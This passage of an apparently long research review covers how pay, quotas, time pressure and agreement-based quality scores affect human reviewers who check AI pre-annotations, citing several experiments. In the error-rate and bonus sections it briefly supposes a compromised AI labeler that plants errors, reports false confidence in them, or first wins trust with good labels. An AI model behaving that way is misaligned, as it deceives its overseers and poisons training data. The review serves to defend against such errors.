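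Once per-item pay began, the afternoon shift typed more and made more mistakes, while the morning shift typed about as much as before and made fewer. The fines were small for both shifts, but the morning shift was five times more likely to pay one, which seems to have been enough to reverse the effect of per-item pay on quality. Before the change, when everyone earned a fixed wage, closer checking had not reduced errors, and the morning shift had produced less, perhaps because the reprimands were discouraging.

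The study has a small sample, and the closely checked group always worked in the morning, so the time of day could have affected the results. Heywood and colleagues also measured mistakes that people made themselves. Pay may have a different effect on whether people miss mistakes made by someone else or by a machine. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that per-item pay always produces careless work.

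### When there isn't enough work

In the invented example, each second was worth a cent because the reviewer always had another item waiting. This is often not true of real work, since many data workers spend hours each week waiting for tasks.

Suppose only 50 items arrive in an hour, all reserved for one reviewer who is paid per item. The reviewer earns $5 whether they approve everything, which takes a little over eight minutes, or check everything, which takes 52 and a half. Checking no longer reduces their pay. It only takes up free time, which may not be worth much to someone who has to stay at the computer in case more work appears.

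If the pay is $10 an hour with no cap, and waiting is unpaid, the incentive reverses. The fast reviewer is paid for about eight minutes and earns $1.39, while the careful one earns $8.75. This arrangement unintentionally rewards checking, but it rewards needlessly slow work just as much.

A shortage of work encourages reviewers to check only if the next items will still be there when they finish. In a shared queue, a reviewer who stops to check may lose the next item to someone else. Reviewers who can't see how much work remains may also rush in case there is more.

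### When the reviewer doesn't know the error rate

The acceptance rule also assumes that the reviewer knows how likely each label is to be right. In both Holstein's and Bansal's models, the person sees the AI's confidence and correctly trusts it. A real reviewer may see no confidence score, or one that is badly wrong.

Under flat per-item pay, the share of wrong labels hardly changes the financial decision. If 20% of the labels were wrong instead of 5%, checking everything would take an average of 72 seconds per label and earn $5 an hour, slightly less than at the lower error rate. Approving everything would still earn $36 an hour.

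The error rate matters more when right answers earn more than wrong ones. The person in the earlier example would accept any answer at least 70% likely to be right. After a long run of good labels, they might assume that the machine is right 95% of the time. If it is right only half the time on a new subject, accepting those labels earns them an average of 3 cents each, while working out the answers would earn 5. They have no way of knowing that they now earn less by accepting.

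A compromised labeler could cause the same mistake on purpose by reporting high confidence in its planted errors. Conversely, a reviewer who underestimates the machine will check more than the rule recommends, which lowers their earnings but may improve the data.

Reviewers may be just as unsure of their own accuracy. Bansal and colleagues simplify the algebra by assuming that a person is equally accurate on every item. That assumption doesn't fit the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, where workers caught most of the invented numbers but missed most of the errors that broke a definition. Spending a full minute on a label isn't worthwhile if the reviewer doesn't understand the rule it breaks.

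Treating review as a choice between accepting an answer and working it out from scratch also leaves out the errors a reviewer notices at a glance. Even someone approving a label every 10 seconds will probably stop at a car labeled "banana". The errors most likely to get through are the ones that take the full minute to check, so a fast reviewer's catch rate could be fairly high on easy mistakes and close to zero on subtle ones.

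### When reviewers care about more than money

Both models describe a rational person who weighs rewards, penalties and effort. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that people may have biases or different attitudes to risk, and that their experiment doesn't capture motives such as career advancement or professional commitment. Many reviewers presumably also want to do the job properly, or would at least feel bad about approving something they suspected was wrong.

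The rule can include that feeling as an extra penalty, *g*, for submitting a wrong answer. The last term becomes λ/(γ + β + *g*), so a more conscientious person needs a more reliable machine before accepting its answer. If *g* is large enough, someone may check carefully even when the vendor pays the same for right and wrong labels. In the per-item example, though, avoiding wrong answers would have to be worth about $30 an hour to the reviewer for this to happen.

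Heywood and colleagues found signs of such motives in their data-entry experiment. Students who said the work was meaningful made fewer errors and typed almost 700 more words a day. Those who thought another internship would be hard to find also made fewer errors and typed more, perhaps because they had more to lose by doing the job badly. Neither group was chosen at random, so the attitudes may not have caused the better work.

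Heywood and colleagues also projected from their data how "committed" workers would perform. These workers found the job meaningful, thought alternatives were scarce and had expected relatively low pay. On a fixed wage with few checks, they would produce about the same amount and quality of work as uncommitted workers on per-item pay with frequent checks. A vendor might therefore get careful reviewing by hiring people who care about the work, as long as its quota leaves them enough time to review carefully.

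## What happens when correcting takes extra work or time is short

According to the acceptance rule, people will set a lower standard for the machine's answer when working out their own takes more effort. A vendor can add to that effort by making reviewers fix every label they reject, or by giving them less time. Researchers have tested both, but only Beck and colleagues did so with people approving and rejecting pre-annotations.

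### An experiment with ten emissions tables

Beck and colleagues paid each of their 2,784 crowdworkers a flat £1.95 to check an AI's figure in ten emissions tables. A worker who spent longer on a table earned nothing extra for it, much as under per-item pay. Everyone saw the same ten tables, but the researchers varied three things at random, which produced eight groups:

- About half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The rest only had to mark it as wrong.
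- About half saw three correct figures at the start, and the others saw three wrong ones.
- About half saw an offer, just before they began, of an extra £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers.

The results cover only the last seven tables, where the AI's figure was wrong in four and right in three. Beck and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder for them to pick out a favorable comparison afterwards.

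### Why fewer corrections did not lower accuracy

Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak and connect it to a familiar problem in surveys, where people start to avoid certain answers once they notice that those answers lead to follow-up questions.

Workers who had to supply figures missed more errors, yet in the raw comparison they were right 68% of the time and the others 66%. They must have gained more on the three correct figures than they lost on the four wrong ones. For example, if undercorrection rose by 3 percentage points, overcorrection would have to fall by almost 9 to produce a two-point gain.

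The gain disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, but the drops in rejections and overcorrection remained. In describing the regression, Beck and colleagues don't say whether the rise in undercorrection also remained. So the extra work fairly clearly made people reject less, but it is a little less clear that it made them miss more errors.

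Saving effort may not be the only reason people overcorrected less. Someone who has to find the right figure may discover while looking for it that the AI was already correct, which would also reduce overcorrection. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and both may be true.

Whether a vendor should worry about this depends on where the rejected labels go. If 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong and reviewers' corrections go straight into the training data, reducing overcorrection by one percentage point would save up to 95 good labels, while increasing undercorrection by one point would leave 5 more bad ones. In that case, making reviewers supply the answer looks like a good idea. But if someone else fixes the rejected labels, the 95 needless rejections mostly waste time, while the 5 missed errors stay in the data. A vendor that suspects a compromised labeler would care most about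 those 5 errors.

Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the job, with one group judging the labels and another correcting the rejected ones. Meta's team used a similar arrangement for SAM 3. Splitting the job should remove the reason to avoid rejections, but Beck and colleagues didn't test it. A reviewer who never has to find the right answer might also reject correct labels more freely.

Drawing an outline takes far longer than typing one number, so a reviewer who had to redraw every rejected outline would have a much stronger reason to approve the AI's suggestions. Beck and colleagues also acknowledge that ten tables may be too few for the work of correcting to tire reviewers. Both points suggest that the effect could be larger in real annotation work, but nobody has measured it there.

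### The bonus and the first three tables

Offering a £0.75 bonus to the top 10% of workers made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to either kind of error. The incentive was weak because an average worker had a one-in-ten chance of winning it, which made it worth about 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 fee. Workers may also have doubted that they could reach the top 10%.

Beck and colleagues think that many workers were already doing their best. Some had sent messages saying they enjoyed the task, and workers often spent longer on each screen than the researchers expected. The type of error mattered far more than the money. Workers missed most of the errors that broke one of the task's rules, and a bonus does little to help someone who doesn't understand the rule. The result may not apply to bonuses for each correct answer, which other experiments have tested.

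Whether the first three figures were wrong or correct made no noticeable difference to how suspicious workers were of the next seven. They may have judged each table afresh, or their opinions of AI may already have been too firm for three examples to change. This is mildly reassuring about an attacker who supplies good labels at first to win reviewers' trust, but a reviewer might see thousands of good labels, rather than three, before the first planted error.

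### Time spent and opinions of AI

Workers averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on correct ones. Total time was almost unrelated to accuracy in the raw data, but in the regression, slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

The workers chose their own pace, and a slow worker may be careful, confused or taking a break, so this finding is not evidence for or against a time limit. Researchers have to impose a limit to measure its effect.

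The workers' opinions of AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 workers answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. The more skeptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed about as well as the AI enthusiasts. That is a little worrying, because a vendor that recruits without asking about AI will probably get workers like those who hadn't taken the survey.

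Researchers can't randomly assign people's opinions of AI, so another trait may explain the skeptics' better results. For example, skeptics might read more carefully. Even so, Beck and colleagues raise the possibility that AI researchers, who presumably like AI more than most people do, would be especially poor at checking their own systems.

### Puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers chose medicines for a series of sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules, and the screen showed everything workers needed to make the choice. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

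One group of workers saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, which is close to how a reviewer sees a pre-annotation. A second group had to answer before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answers. A third group got no help, and a fourth got a random mixture of the three conditions. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a worker followed.

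Participants saw two timers on the screen, meant to create time pressure. One showed the time left in the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. The second timer turned red at zero, but participants could keep working, so it put less pressure on them than a task timer that cuts off a worker's pay.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. When the AI's recommendation came with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without the timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But the researchers noticed that people kept working fast after the timers were removed, which made the blocks with and without timers harder to compare.

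In the second experiment, each of 316 new participants had a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or with none. The difference was much clearer than in the first experiment.

| Help from the AI | Overreliance, no timers / timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers / timers | Average score, no timers / timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86 / 44 | 66% / 51% |
| Recommendation shown with the puzzle | 41% / 59% | 76 / 41 | 77% / 74% |
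| Recommendation shown after a first answer | 36% / 44% | 79 / 55 | 79% / 76% |
| Random mixture | 50% / 44% | 76 / 54 | 73% / 73% |

When the recommendation came with the puzzle, the timers raised overreliance by a statistically significant 18 percentage points. The average score fell by only 3 points, partly because the AI was usually right and partly because an inferior medicine earned half marks.

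At the average speeds, a worker would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them, though the average score would be slightly lower. With timers, the worker would also follow about seven inferior or wrong recommendations instead of three. A manager who tracks only finished items and overall accuracy might favor the timers without noticing that workers follow more bad recommendations.

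Some people consistently relied on the AI much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would rely on it heavily in the second half of the session from what they had done in the first. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles done under time pressure, the more reliant half of the participants scored 55% when the recommendation came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. The less reliant half gained nothing from answering first and took longer.

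### Pathologists with ten seconds

Crowdworkers solving puzzles about aliens may not behave like trained professionals. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task on the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen.

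Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three quarters of that time, but participants could still submit an answer after the countdown ended. The AI was a real model that was quite accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the others.

The researchers measured how far each person moved from their original estimate toward the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis, reports almost the same rise, from 0.48 to 0.54, but it uses the same estimates from the same 28 people, so it isn't a replication.

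The 2026 analysis also measures how often people gave up a correct answer to follow the AI. Some genetic tests only work properly if at least 25% of the cells are tumor cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened 19 times each with and without the countdown.

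The countdown made people rely on the AI more but did not make these reversals more common. Rosbach and colleagues argue that it made them more severe. The average error in the reversed cases was about 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. The gap is large, but with only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, it could easily be due to chance.

The 7% figure is a share of all the estimates, including the many where the AI was right or the participant was initially wrong. The rate must have been higher among the cases where an expert was right and the AI was wrong. But nobody repeated the estimates two weeks later without the AI, so some of the reversals may reflect experts' own inconsistency rather than the AI's influence.

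The AI still helped overall. Without the AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, the average error was 11.7 points when there was no countdown and 12.2 when there was one. As in the alien puzzles, people in a hurry did better with an imperfect AI than with none, which is probably why overreliance is easy to tolerate.

Rosbach and colleagues tested a timer on each task, but they point out that pathologists normally feel rushed because of the number of samples waiting. That pressure is more like a throughput quota in annotation work.

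### Losing money for wrong answers

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested time pressure alongside a financial penalty. They asked 302 crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an answer, saw an AI's opinion, and then gave a final answer. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three pay rules:

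- In the baseline condition, a correct answer earned $0.50.
- In the payment-loss condition, a correct answer earned $0.50 and a wrong one cost $0.80.
- In the timed condition, a correct answer earned $0.50 only if it came within 30 seconds.

One group saw only the AI's verdict. A second also saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI, and a third saw a written explanation from ChatGPT. ChatGPT would write an explanation for either verdict, so a plausible explanation didn't show that the verdict was right. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

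They measured how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one, and how often people who started with a correct answer kept it when the AI disagreed. The second behavior is closer to catching an error.

Under the penalty, people spent 40% longer on their first answer than in the baseline condition and 10% longer on their second. They may have been more careful, but their accuracy hardly changed. People who saw no explanation stuck to their correct answers 6% less often under the penalty, and those who saw ChatGPT's explanations did so 8% less often. People who saw highlighted words stuck to their correct answers no less often under the penalty, and they switched more often to the AI's answer when it was right.

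In the acceptance rule, the difference between what a right and a wrong answer earn rose from $0.50 to $1.30. That should have made people more willing to check for themselves, and the extra time they took suggests that it did. But checking barely works on this task, where people can tell fake reviews from genuine ones only about 55% of the time. At that rate, someone would lose about 8 cents per review on average under the penalty, and they would need to be right almost 62% of the time to break even. Such a person could reasonably give up on their own judgment, even though the AI was no better.

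The study therefore isn't a good test of how penalties affect reviewers who can find the errors if they look. Haduong and Smith also guaranteed everyone $20 an hour, which would have made the losses matter much less to anyone who thought about it. And the penalty both changed the size of the stakes and added the threat of a loss, so the two effects can't be separated.

The time limit hurt performance more. It slightly lowered accuracy, and it made people who saw ChatGPT's explanations significantly worse at both taking good advice and resisting bad advice. Participants in the timed condition used only about 20 of their 30 seconds per review on average, so they seem to have rushed because a clock was running rather than because they ran out of time. One said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

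### When less time means less reliance

Time pressure hasn't increased reliance on AI in every experiment. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and coauthors in which people answered first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. Giving people less time to look at the problem before answering didn't consistently increase their reliance on the AI. Giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the recommendation usually reduced it.

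A likely explanation is that people in a hurry stick with whatever answer is already in place. Someone who has just given an answer can keep it by doing nothing, but needs time to weigh the AI's alternative. With a pre-annotation, the answer already in place is the AI's, so doing nothing keeps that one. If this explanation is right, time pressure would reduce reliance on the AI in Cao's experiment and increase undercorrection in annotation.

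This fits the results of Swaroop and colleagues, who found the biggest rise in overreliance when the recommendation appeared with the puzzle. It also fits the pathology study, where the AI's estimate was on the screen from the start of the second round. It fits Haduong and Smith's results less well, because their participants answered first and time pressure still made some of them more likely to abandon a correct answer. Perhaps those answers were easy to give up because they were little better than guesses.

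Rosbach and colleagues cite other studies of time pressure with conflicting results, and conclude that its effect may depend on the task. The results may also differ partly because researchers measure different things. A person who copies the AI more often will follow more of its good advice and more of its bad advice, and measuring only agreement doesn't separate the two. For annotation, the useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI labels that reviewers catch. None of these experiments measured it on pre-annotations under a quota.

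### Patent examiners after a promotion

The US patent office provides evidence from a real workplace. Its examiners have a set number of hours for each application, and they get fewer hours as they rise in rank. An examiner near the top gets roughly half the time a junior one would for the same kind of application.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual patent examiners through a series of promotions. They compared each examiner with their own earlier record because senior and junior examiners may differ in ways unrelated to promotion. After promotions, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which makes it unlikely that the examiners had simply become better at recognizing good inventions.

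However, promoted examiners have more experience as well as a different time allowance, and those at senior ranks have less supervision. Promotions weren't random, so the study can't rule out these other explanations as firmly as an experiment could.

Reviewing patents also differs from reviewing labels. An examiner spends hours rather than seconds on an application, and the claims come from an applicant who wants them approved. Whether an invention is obvious can be debatable, while many labels have one right answer. Examiners are also trained government employees with careers to protect, whereas a crowdworker may never work for the same client again.

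Rejecting an application also takes more work than granting one. The examiner has to set out legal grounds, and the applicant can reply and amend the claims, while a grant ends the examination. So a hurried examiner faces both pressures that the experiments tested separately. A reviewer who has a quota and must also fix every rejected label is in a similar position, and the two pressures could easily make each other worse.

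### Which effect has better evidence

There is better evidence on how the extra work of correcting affects the review of AI labels. Beck and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with thousands of people, using a task that closely resembles real label review, and their result agrees with what survey researchers had already found. A small amount of extra work makes people somewhat less willing to reject a label, whether it is wrong or right, but doesn't necessarily make the finished data less accurate.

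More studies have examined time pressure, and it may well matter more. The 18-point rise in overreliance among the puzzle solvers is the largest clear effect in any of these experiments, and the patent study suggests something similar can happen at work. But another experiment in the same paper found no clear rise, the pathologists were no more likely to abandon a correct answer, and Cao's participants usually relied on the AI less. It seems reasonable to expect more undercorrection when reviewers have a tight time limit and the label is already filled in. No one will know how much more until a vendor, or a researcher working with one, gives similar reviewers different quotas and counts the planted errors each group catches.

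## When quality scores reward agreement

A vendor can count the wrong labels a reviewer misses only if it knows which labels are wrong, which is what it hired the reviewer to find out. So vendors score reviewers on easier measures, such as how often they agree with one another. When the machine is usually right, a reviewer can do well on most of these scores by approving everything.

### What vendors compare

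| Score | What the vendor compares | What the reviewer can gain or lose | Would approving everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | Two or more reviewers' labels for the same item | Acceptance of the work without a second look | Yes, if the other reviewers approve too |
| Gold items | The reviewer's label and an answer the vendor already knows | A place on the project | Usually, if the machine is right on most of them |
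| Senior reviewer's audit | A sample of finished labels and the senior reviewer's opinion of them | More tasks, retraining or removal | Usually, because most of the sample is right |
| Approval rate | Submissions that the vendor or client accepts, as a share of the total | Pay for the item, and sometimes access to other work | Yes, unless someone checks before accepting |
| Automated check | The reviewer's label and a model's label | Depends on what the vendor does about a mismatch | Yes, with a perfect score, if the same model proposed the label |

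*Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators for the vendor Centific marked personal information, such as names and passport numbers, in texts from 13 combinations of language and country. Applicants had to score at least 85% on a qualification test. At least two annotators then marked each text, and Centific accepted their work if their agreement met a cutoff of 85% or higher, depending on the language. Otherwise, an expert picked the better submission and corrected it if necessary.

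In full production, human experts reviewed 10–15% of the data. Their findings went into each annotator's quality score, and managers used the scores to decide who needed retraining, who should leave and who should get more tasks.

Centific's annotators worked without pre-annotations, and the company lists AI assistance as something to try later. Its rules make sense for unassisted work, because two people who independently mark the same passport number are probably right. If Centific applied the same rules to pre-annotations, two people who approved everything would agree on every text, and an expert would look at their work only if it was in the 10–15% sample.

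### Gold items, audits and automated checks

If 5% of the pre-annotations are wrong, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who approves everything scores 95% on a representative sample of gold items. That is well above Centific's 85%, and again higher than the score of the reviewer who catches 70% of the errors but overcorrects 5% of the good labels. On a short test, the reviewer who approves everything may even score 100%, because a random set of 20 gold items has a 36% chance of containing no wrong pre-annotations.

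A vendor can fix much of this by choosing gold items that it knows the machine labeled incorrectly. If half of the gold items have wrong pre-annotations, a reviewer who approves everything scores 50%, and the reviewer who catches 70% of the errors scores 82.5%. Reporting the catch rate and the overcorrection rate separately would be better still.

Gold items can also overstate a model's accuracy. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked three groups of students to label tweets and gave two of the groups suggestions from a model. (This is not the Beck who ran the emissions experiment.) They mixed in 60 tweets that experts had already labeled. The model's suggestions were right on 97% of these tweets for one group and 94% for the other, probably because it had trained on the same pool of expert-labeled tweets.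 It was right on only 68% of the expert-labeled tweets held back from its training.

A student who approved every suggestion would have beaten both groups' average test scores, which were 91% and 83%. One student did almost exactly that, spending less than a second on each tweet. The researchers discarded this student's work because of the speed, but it would have looked excellent if judged by the test score alone.

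Sometimes the answer key is biased toward the machine's labels because the people who made it started from the machine's output. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* with five trained students and 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student labeled the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different program. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels, and the form had a mark on each line to discourage them from approving it without thinking.

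One program identified the part of speech correctly for 95.3% of words when scored against the human-made key, and for 97.6% when scored against the key made by correcting its own output. Using the corrected key thus removed about half of its apparent errors. A fifth student, who didn't know which key was which, preferred the human-made answer in 64% of the cases where the two keys differed. For the other program, the preference was a less convincing 57%. At least some of the removed errors were probably real, and a reviewer who caught one would lose a point on a test that used the corrected key.

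Audits have a similar weakness, because a senior reviewer usually sees a label that a machine proposed and a person already approved. If the senior reviewer notices 70% of the errors left by someone who approves everything, that person's audit score would be 96.5%, higher than their true accuracy of 95%.

An automated check that uses the model that proposed a label will pass anyone who approved it, but a second model can help if it makes different mistakes. When the students in Berzak's experiment approved a part-of-speech label that differed from the other program's, the judges preferred the human-made answer 85% of the time for one program and 74% for the other. When both programs had produced the approved label, the judges were almost evenly split. The programs differed on fewer than 50 of these words in each case, but a vendor could reasonably send approved labels that don't match a second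 model's to a senior reviewer.

A second model won't always be so independent. Schroeder and colleagues found that labels from Meta's Llama model matched GPT-4's better than either model's matched people's. So a reviewer who correctly rejected GPT-4's suggestion might also get a bad mark when checked against Llama.

### Why careless reviewers agree

Two reviewers who approve everything agree 100% of the time. Suppose that 5% of the pre-annotations are wrong, and that a careful reviewer catches 70% of them, never rejects a good label and always finds the right correction. If two careful reviewers catch errors independently, their agreement scores would look like this:

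| | Colleague approves everything | Colleague is careful |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves everything** | 100% | 96.5% |
| **Reviewer is careful** | 96.5% | 97.9% |

A reviewer whose colleagues approve everything loses 3.5 points of agreement by being careful. If the colleagues are careful too, being careful gains 1.4 points, but it takes more effort. Real reviewers also reject some correct labels, which lowers the scores of careful reviewers further. If two careful reviewers each rejected 5% of the correct labels, they would agree on only about 89% of items.

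A majority vote can then turn this agreement into a wrong label. If two of three reviewers approve everything, they outvote the third on every error that person catches. With two careful reviewers and one who approves everything, the vote catches 49% of the errors, because both careful reviewers must notice an error to outvote the third. With three careful reviewers, it catches 78%, which is more than any of them would catch alone.

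Agreement scores can penalize reviewers for rejecting a label they are certain is wrong. To match a colleague, the reviewer has to guess whether the colleague noticed the error too. In the emissions experiment, a worker who spotted an error that broke one of the task's definitions would match a randomly chosen colleague about 31% of the time by rejecting the figure and about 69% of the time by approving it.

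Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that scoring simple agreement rewards people for giving the most common answer too often. Answering honestly earns the best expected score only if, whatever answer a person reaches, a colleague is more likely to have reached that answer than any other. This is usually true for easy errors but not for errors that most reviewers miss, which are the ones a vendor most needs someone to report.

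### Evidence that suggestions raise agreement

The theme-tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues had 410 participants. It used 200 excerpts in the main dataset and repeated part of the study with 200 from a second dataset. Most participants worked on 20 excerpts, and five people labeled each excerpt. Some participants saw no suggestions, some saw a list of suggested themes, with or without a note that they came from an AI, and others saw the suggested themes already highlighted on the answer form.

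The suggestions roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's labels that won a majority vote, and they had an even larger effect on unanimous votes. Without suggestions, all five people chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the suggestions were already highlighted, which is the closest arrangement to normal pre-annotation, all five chose 38%.

Each participant also answered two check questions, chosen because nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed on the answers. These worked much like gold items. About 12% of the answers to them were wrong, and suggestions made no clear difference to that rate. So a vendor watching only the check questions would not have noticed that GPT-4 was changing the other labels.

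The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its own labels that are correct. A vendor could easily mistake the higher score for proof that the model was good at labeling.

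Schroeder and colleagues argue only that showing several people the same suggestions will raise their agreement, whether or not the suggestions are right. These results don't show that the suggested labels were worse. The participants had no special knowledge of the communities, and experts might have resisted the suggestions more.

Researchers noticed the problem long before modern language models. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two people label the part of speech of every word in a set of English sentences, first from scratch and later with a program's labels already filled in. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people scored 0.947 without help and 0.983 with the best program's labels.

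With the best program, the stronger annotator's accuracy hardly changed (98.4% without help, 98.2% with it), but the mistakes became more systematic. This annotator began labeling past participles as adjectives, as the program often did. Each annotator made four such mistakes, possibly on the same words, in which case the mistakes would have counted as agreement.

A much weaker program, right on 82% of words, reduced the stronger annotator's accuracy from 98.1% to 95.8%. Some of the new errors were so obvious that Fort and Sagot blamed a lapse in concentration. Yet agreement between the two annotators was 0.944, almost the same as without help. These figures are rough, since there were only two annotators and 25 sentences for each program, but the stronger annotator's decline did not show up in the agreement score.

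The weaker annotator improved with both programs, going from 94.1% to 97.1% with the better one. Pre-annotation often raises agreement because people make fewer mistakes. Fort and Sagot describe an earlier project, the Penn Treebank, in which annotators disagreed twice as much when labeling from scratch as when correcting a program's labels, and made about 50% more errors. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that pre-annotation by an accurate program made grammatical labels more consistent without making them worse.

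The German students also did better with suggestions. Without them, agreement was 0.48 and accuracy on the test tweets was 71%. In the two groups that had suggestions, agreement was 0.78 and 0.65, and accuracy was 91% and 83%. The suggestions on the test tweets were unusually good, which exaggerates the gain. But the students rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions overall and were no quicker to accept them in the second round than in the first, so they were not just approving whatever they saw. Since both good suggestions and careless approval produce high agreement, it is weak evidence of either.

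### Paying people by comparing their answers

Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's, for use when nobody knows the truth. The most basic version rewards agreement. More sophisticated versions pay more for matching on a rare answer, or subtract the agreement expected by chance.

Scores that reward agreement are meant to create an equilibrium in which each reviewer does best by working carefully and honestly as long as the others do. But there are always other equilibria in which nobody learns anything about the item, because a reviewer whose colleagues all ignore the evidence gains nothing by looking at it.

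Designers had tried to solve this by making the honest equilibrium pay everyone at least as well as any other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that such designs unrealistically assume each person learns only one thing about each item. Students grading an essay can all see its length and spelling mistakes without reading it properly. If they all grade by length, their grades will match and none of them has to do the reading.

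Their proof concerns payment rules that are based only on graders' reports and set without knowing what honest reports would look like. Suppose a signal that takes little effort to check, such as an essay's length, produces the same pattern of matching grades as careful reading. The two can't be distinguished from the reports, so the rule has to pay the same for both, and every grader is better off using the easier signal. Every rule of this kind has this problem in some situations.

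People don't always settle on a low-effort signal. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported honestly, and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers. But a pre-annotation is unusually easy to coordinate on. Every reviewer assigned to an item sees the same label before doing any work, and approving it is the obvious choice, so reviewers can coordinate without arranging it. The label is also usually right, so a reviewer who relies on it is much harder to detect than one who grades essays by length.

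Gao and colleagues recommend having a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, check some of the reports. A vendor could combine these spot checks with peer prediction, or pay a flat amount for every unchecked item and stop comparing reviewers with one another. They prove that the flat payment never needs more spot checks than any peer-prediction rule they knew of that met their conditions. Peer prediction rewards people for following the group, so if the group is careless, the spot checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of reviewing carefully.

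With the flat payment, careful work is worthwhile when

*p* × (*H* − *L*) ≥ *c*

where *p* is the chance of a spot check, *H* and *L* are the average rewards that careful and careless work earn when checked, and *c* is the cost of being careful. If careful work earns 10 cents when checked, careless work earns 6 cents and the effort is worth 2 cents, the evaluator has to check half of the items.

Gao and colleagues assume that anyone who knew a check was coming would choose to do the work, which may not be true of pre-annotations. Suppose a reviewer earns 10 cents for each label the evaluator checks and finds correct, and the machine is right 95% of the time. Per checked label, a perfect reviewer averages 10 cents and someone who approves everything averages 9.5. The difference is half a cent, so a reviewer who values the effort of reviewing a label at 2 cents would do better to approve everything,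 even if the evaluator checked every label. Larger rewards would help, but Gao and colleagues were thinking mainly of grades and points, which, unlike payments, cost nothing to hand out.

If the vendor pays a bonus for scoring above a cutoff, that can also weaken the incentive to review honestly. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues point out that peer-prediction rules usually guarantee only that honest work earns the highest average score. A reviewer who has safely passed the cutoff gains nothing by catching another error, and honesty may no longer be the best strategy for a reviewer near it.

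### Discounting the machine's answer

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses crowdworkers who secretly copy answers from a chatbot, which is much like approving every pre-annotation. Its method still compares workers with each other, but removes the agreement that a language model's answer can explain.

Their method builds on a peer-prediction score called correlated agreement. With two possible answers, a worker gains a point for matching a colleague on the same item and loses a point for matching the colleague's answer to a different item. Suppose only 5% of comments are toxic. Someone who always answers "not toxic" will match colleagues often, but just as often on different items as on the same one, so the points cancel out.

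Correlated agreement doesn't catch people who copy the same model, because the model's answers change from item to item. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore compare only items to which the model gave the same answer. Among those items, two copiers match as often on different items as on the same one, so their points cancel out. Honest workers can still earn points by agreeing that the model was wrong about an item.

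The earlier example shows the difference. Suppose there are two possible labels, the machine assigns each half the time, and 5% of its labels are wrong. The careful reviewers again catch 70% of the errors and never overcorrect.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlated agreement | After discounting the machine's label |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve everything | 0.500 | 0 |
| One approves everything, one is careful | 0.465 | 0 |
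| Both are careful | 0.479 | 0.047 |

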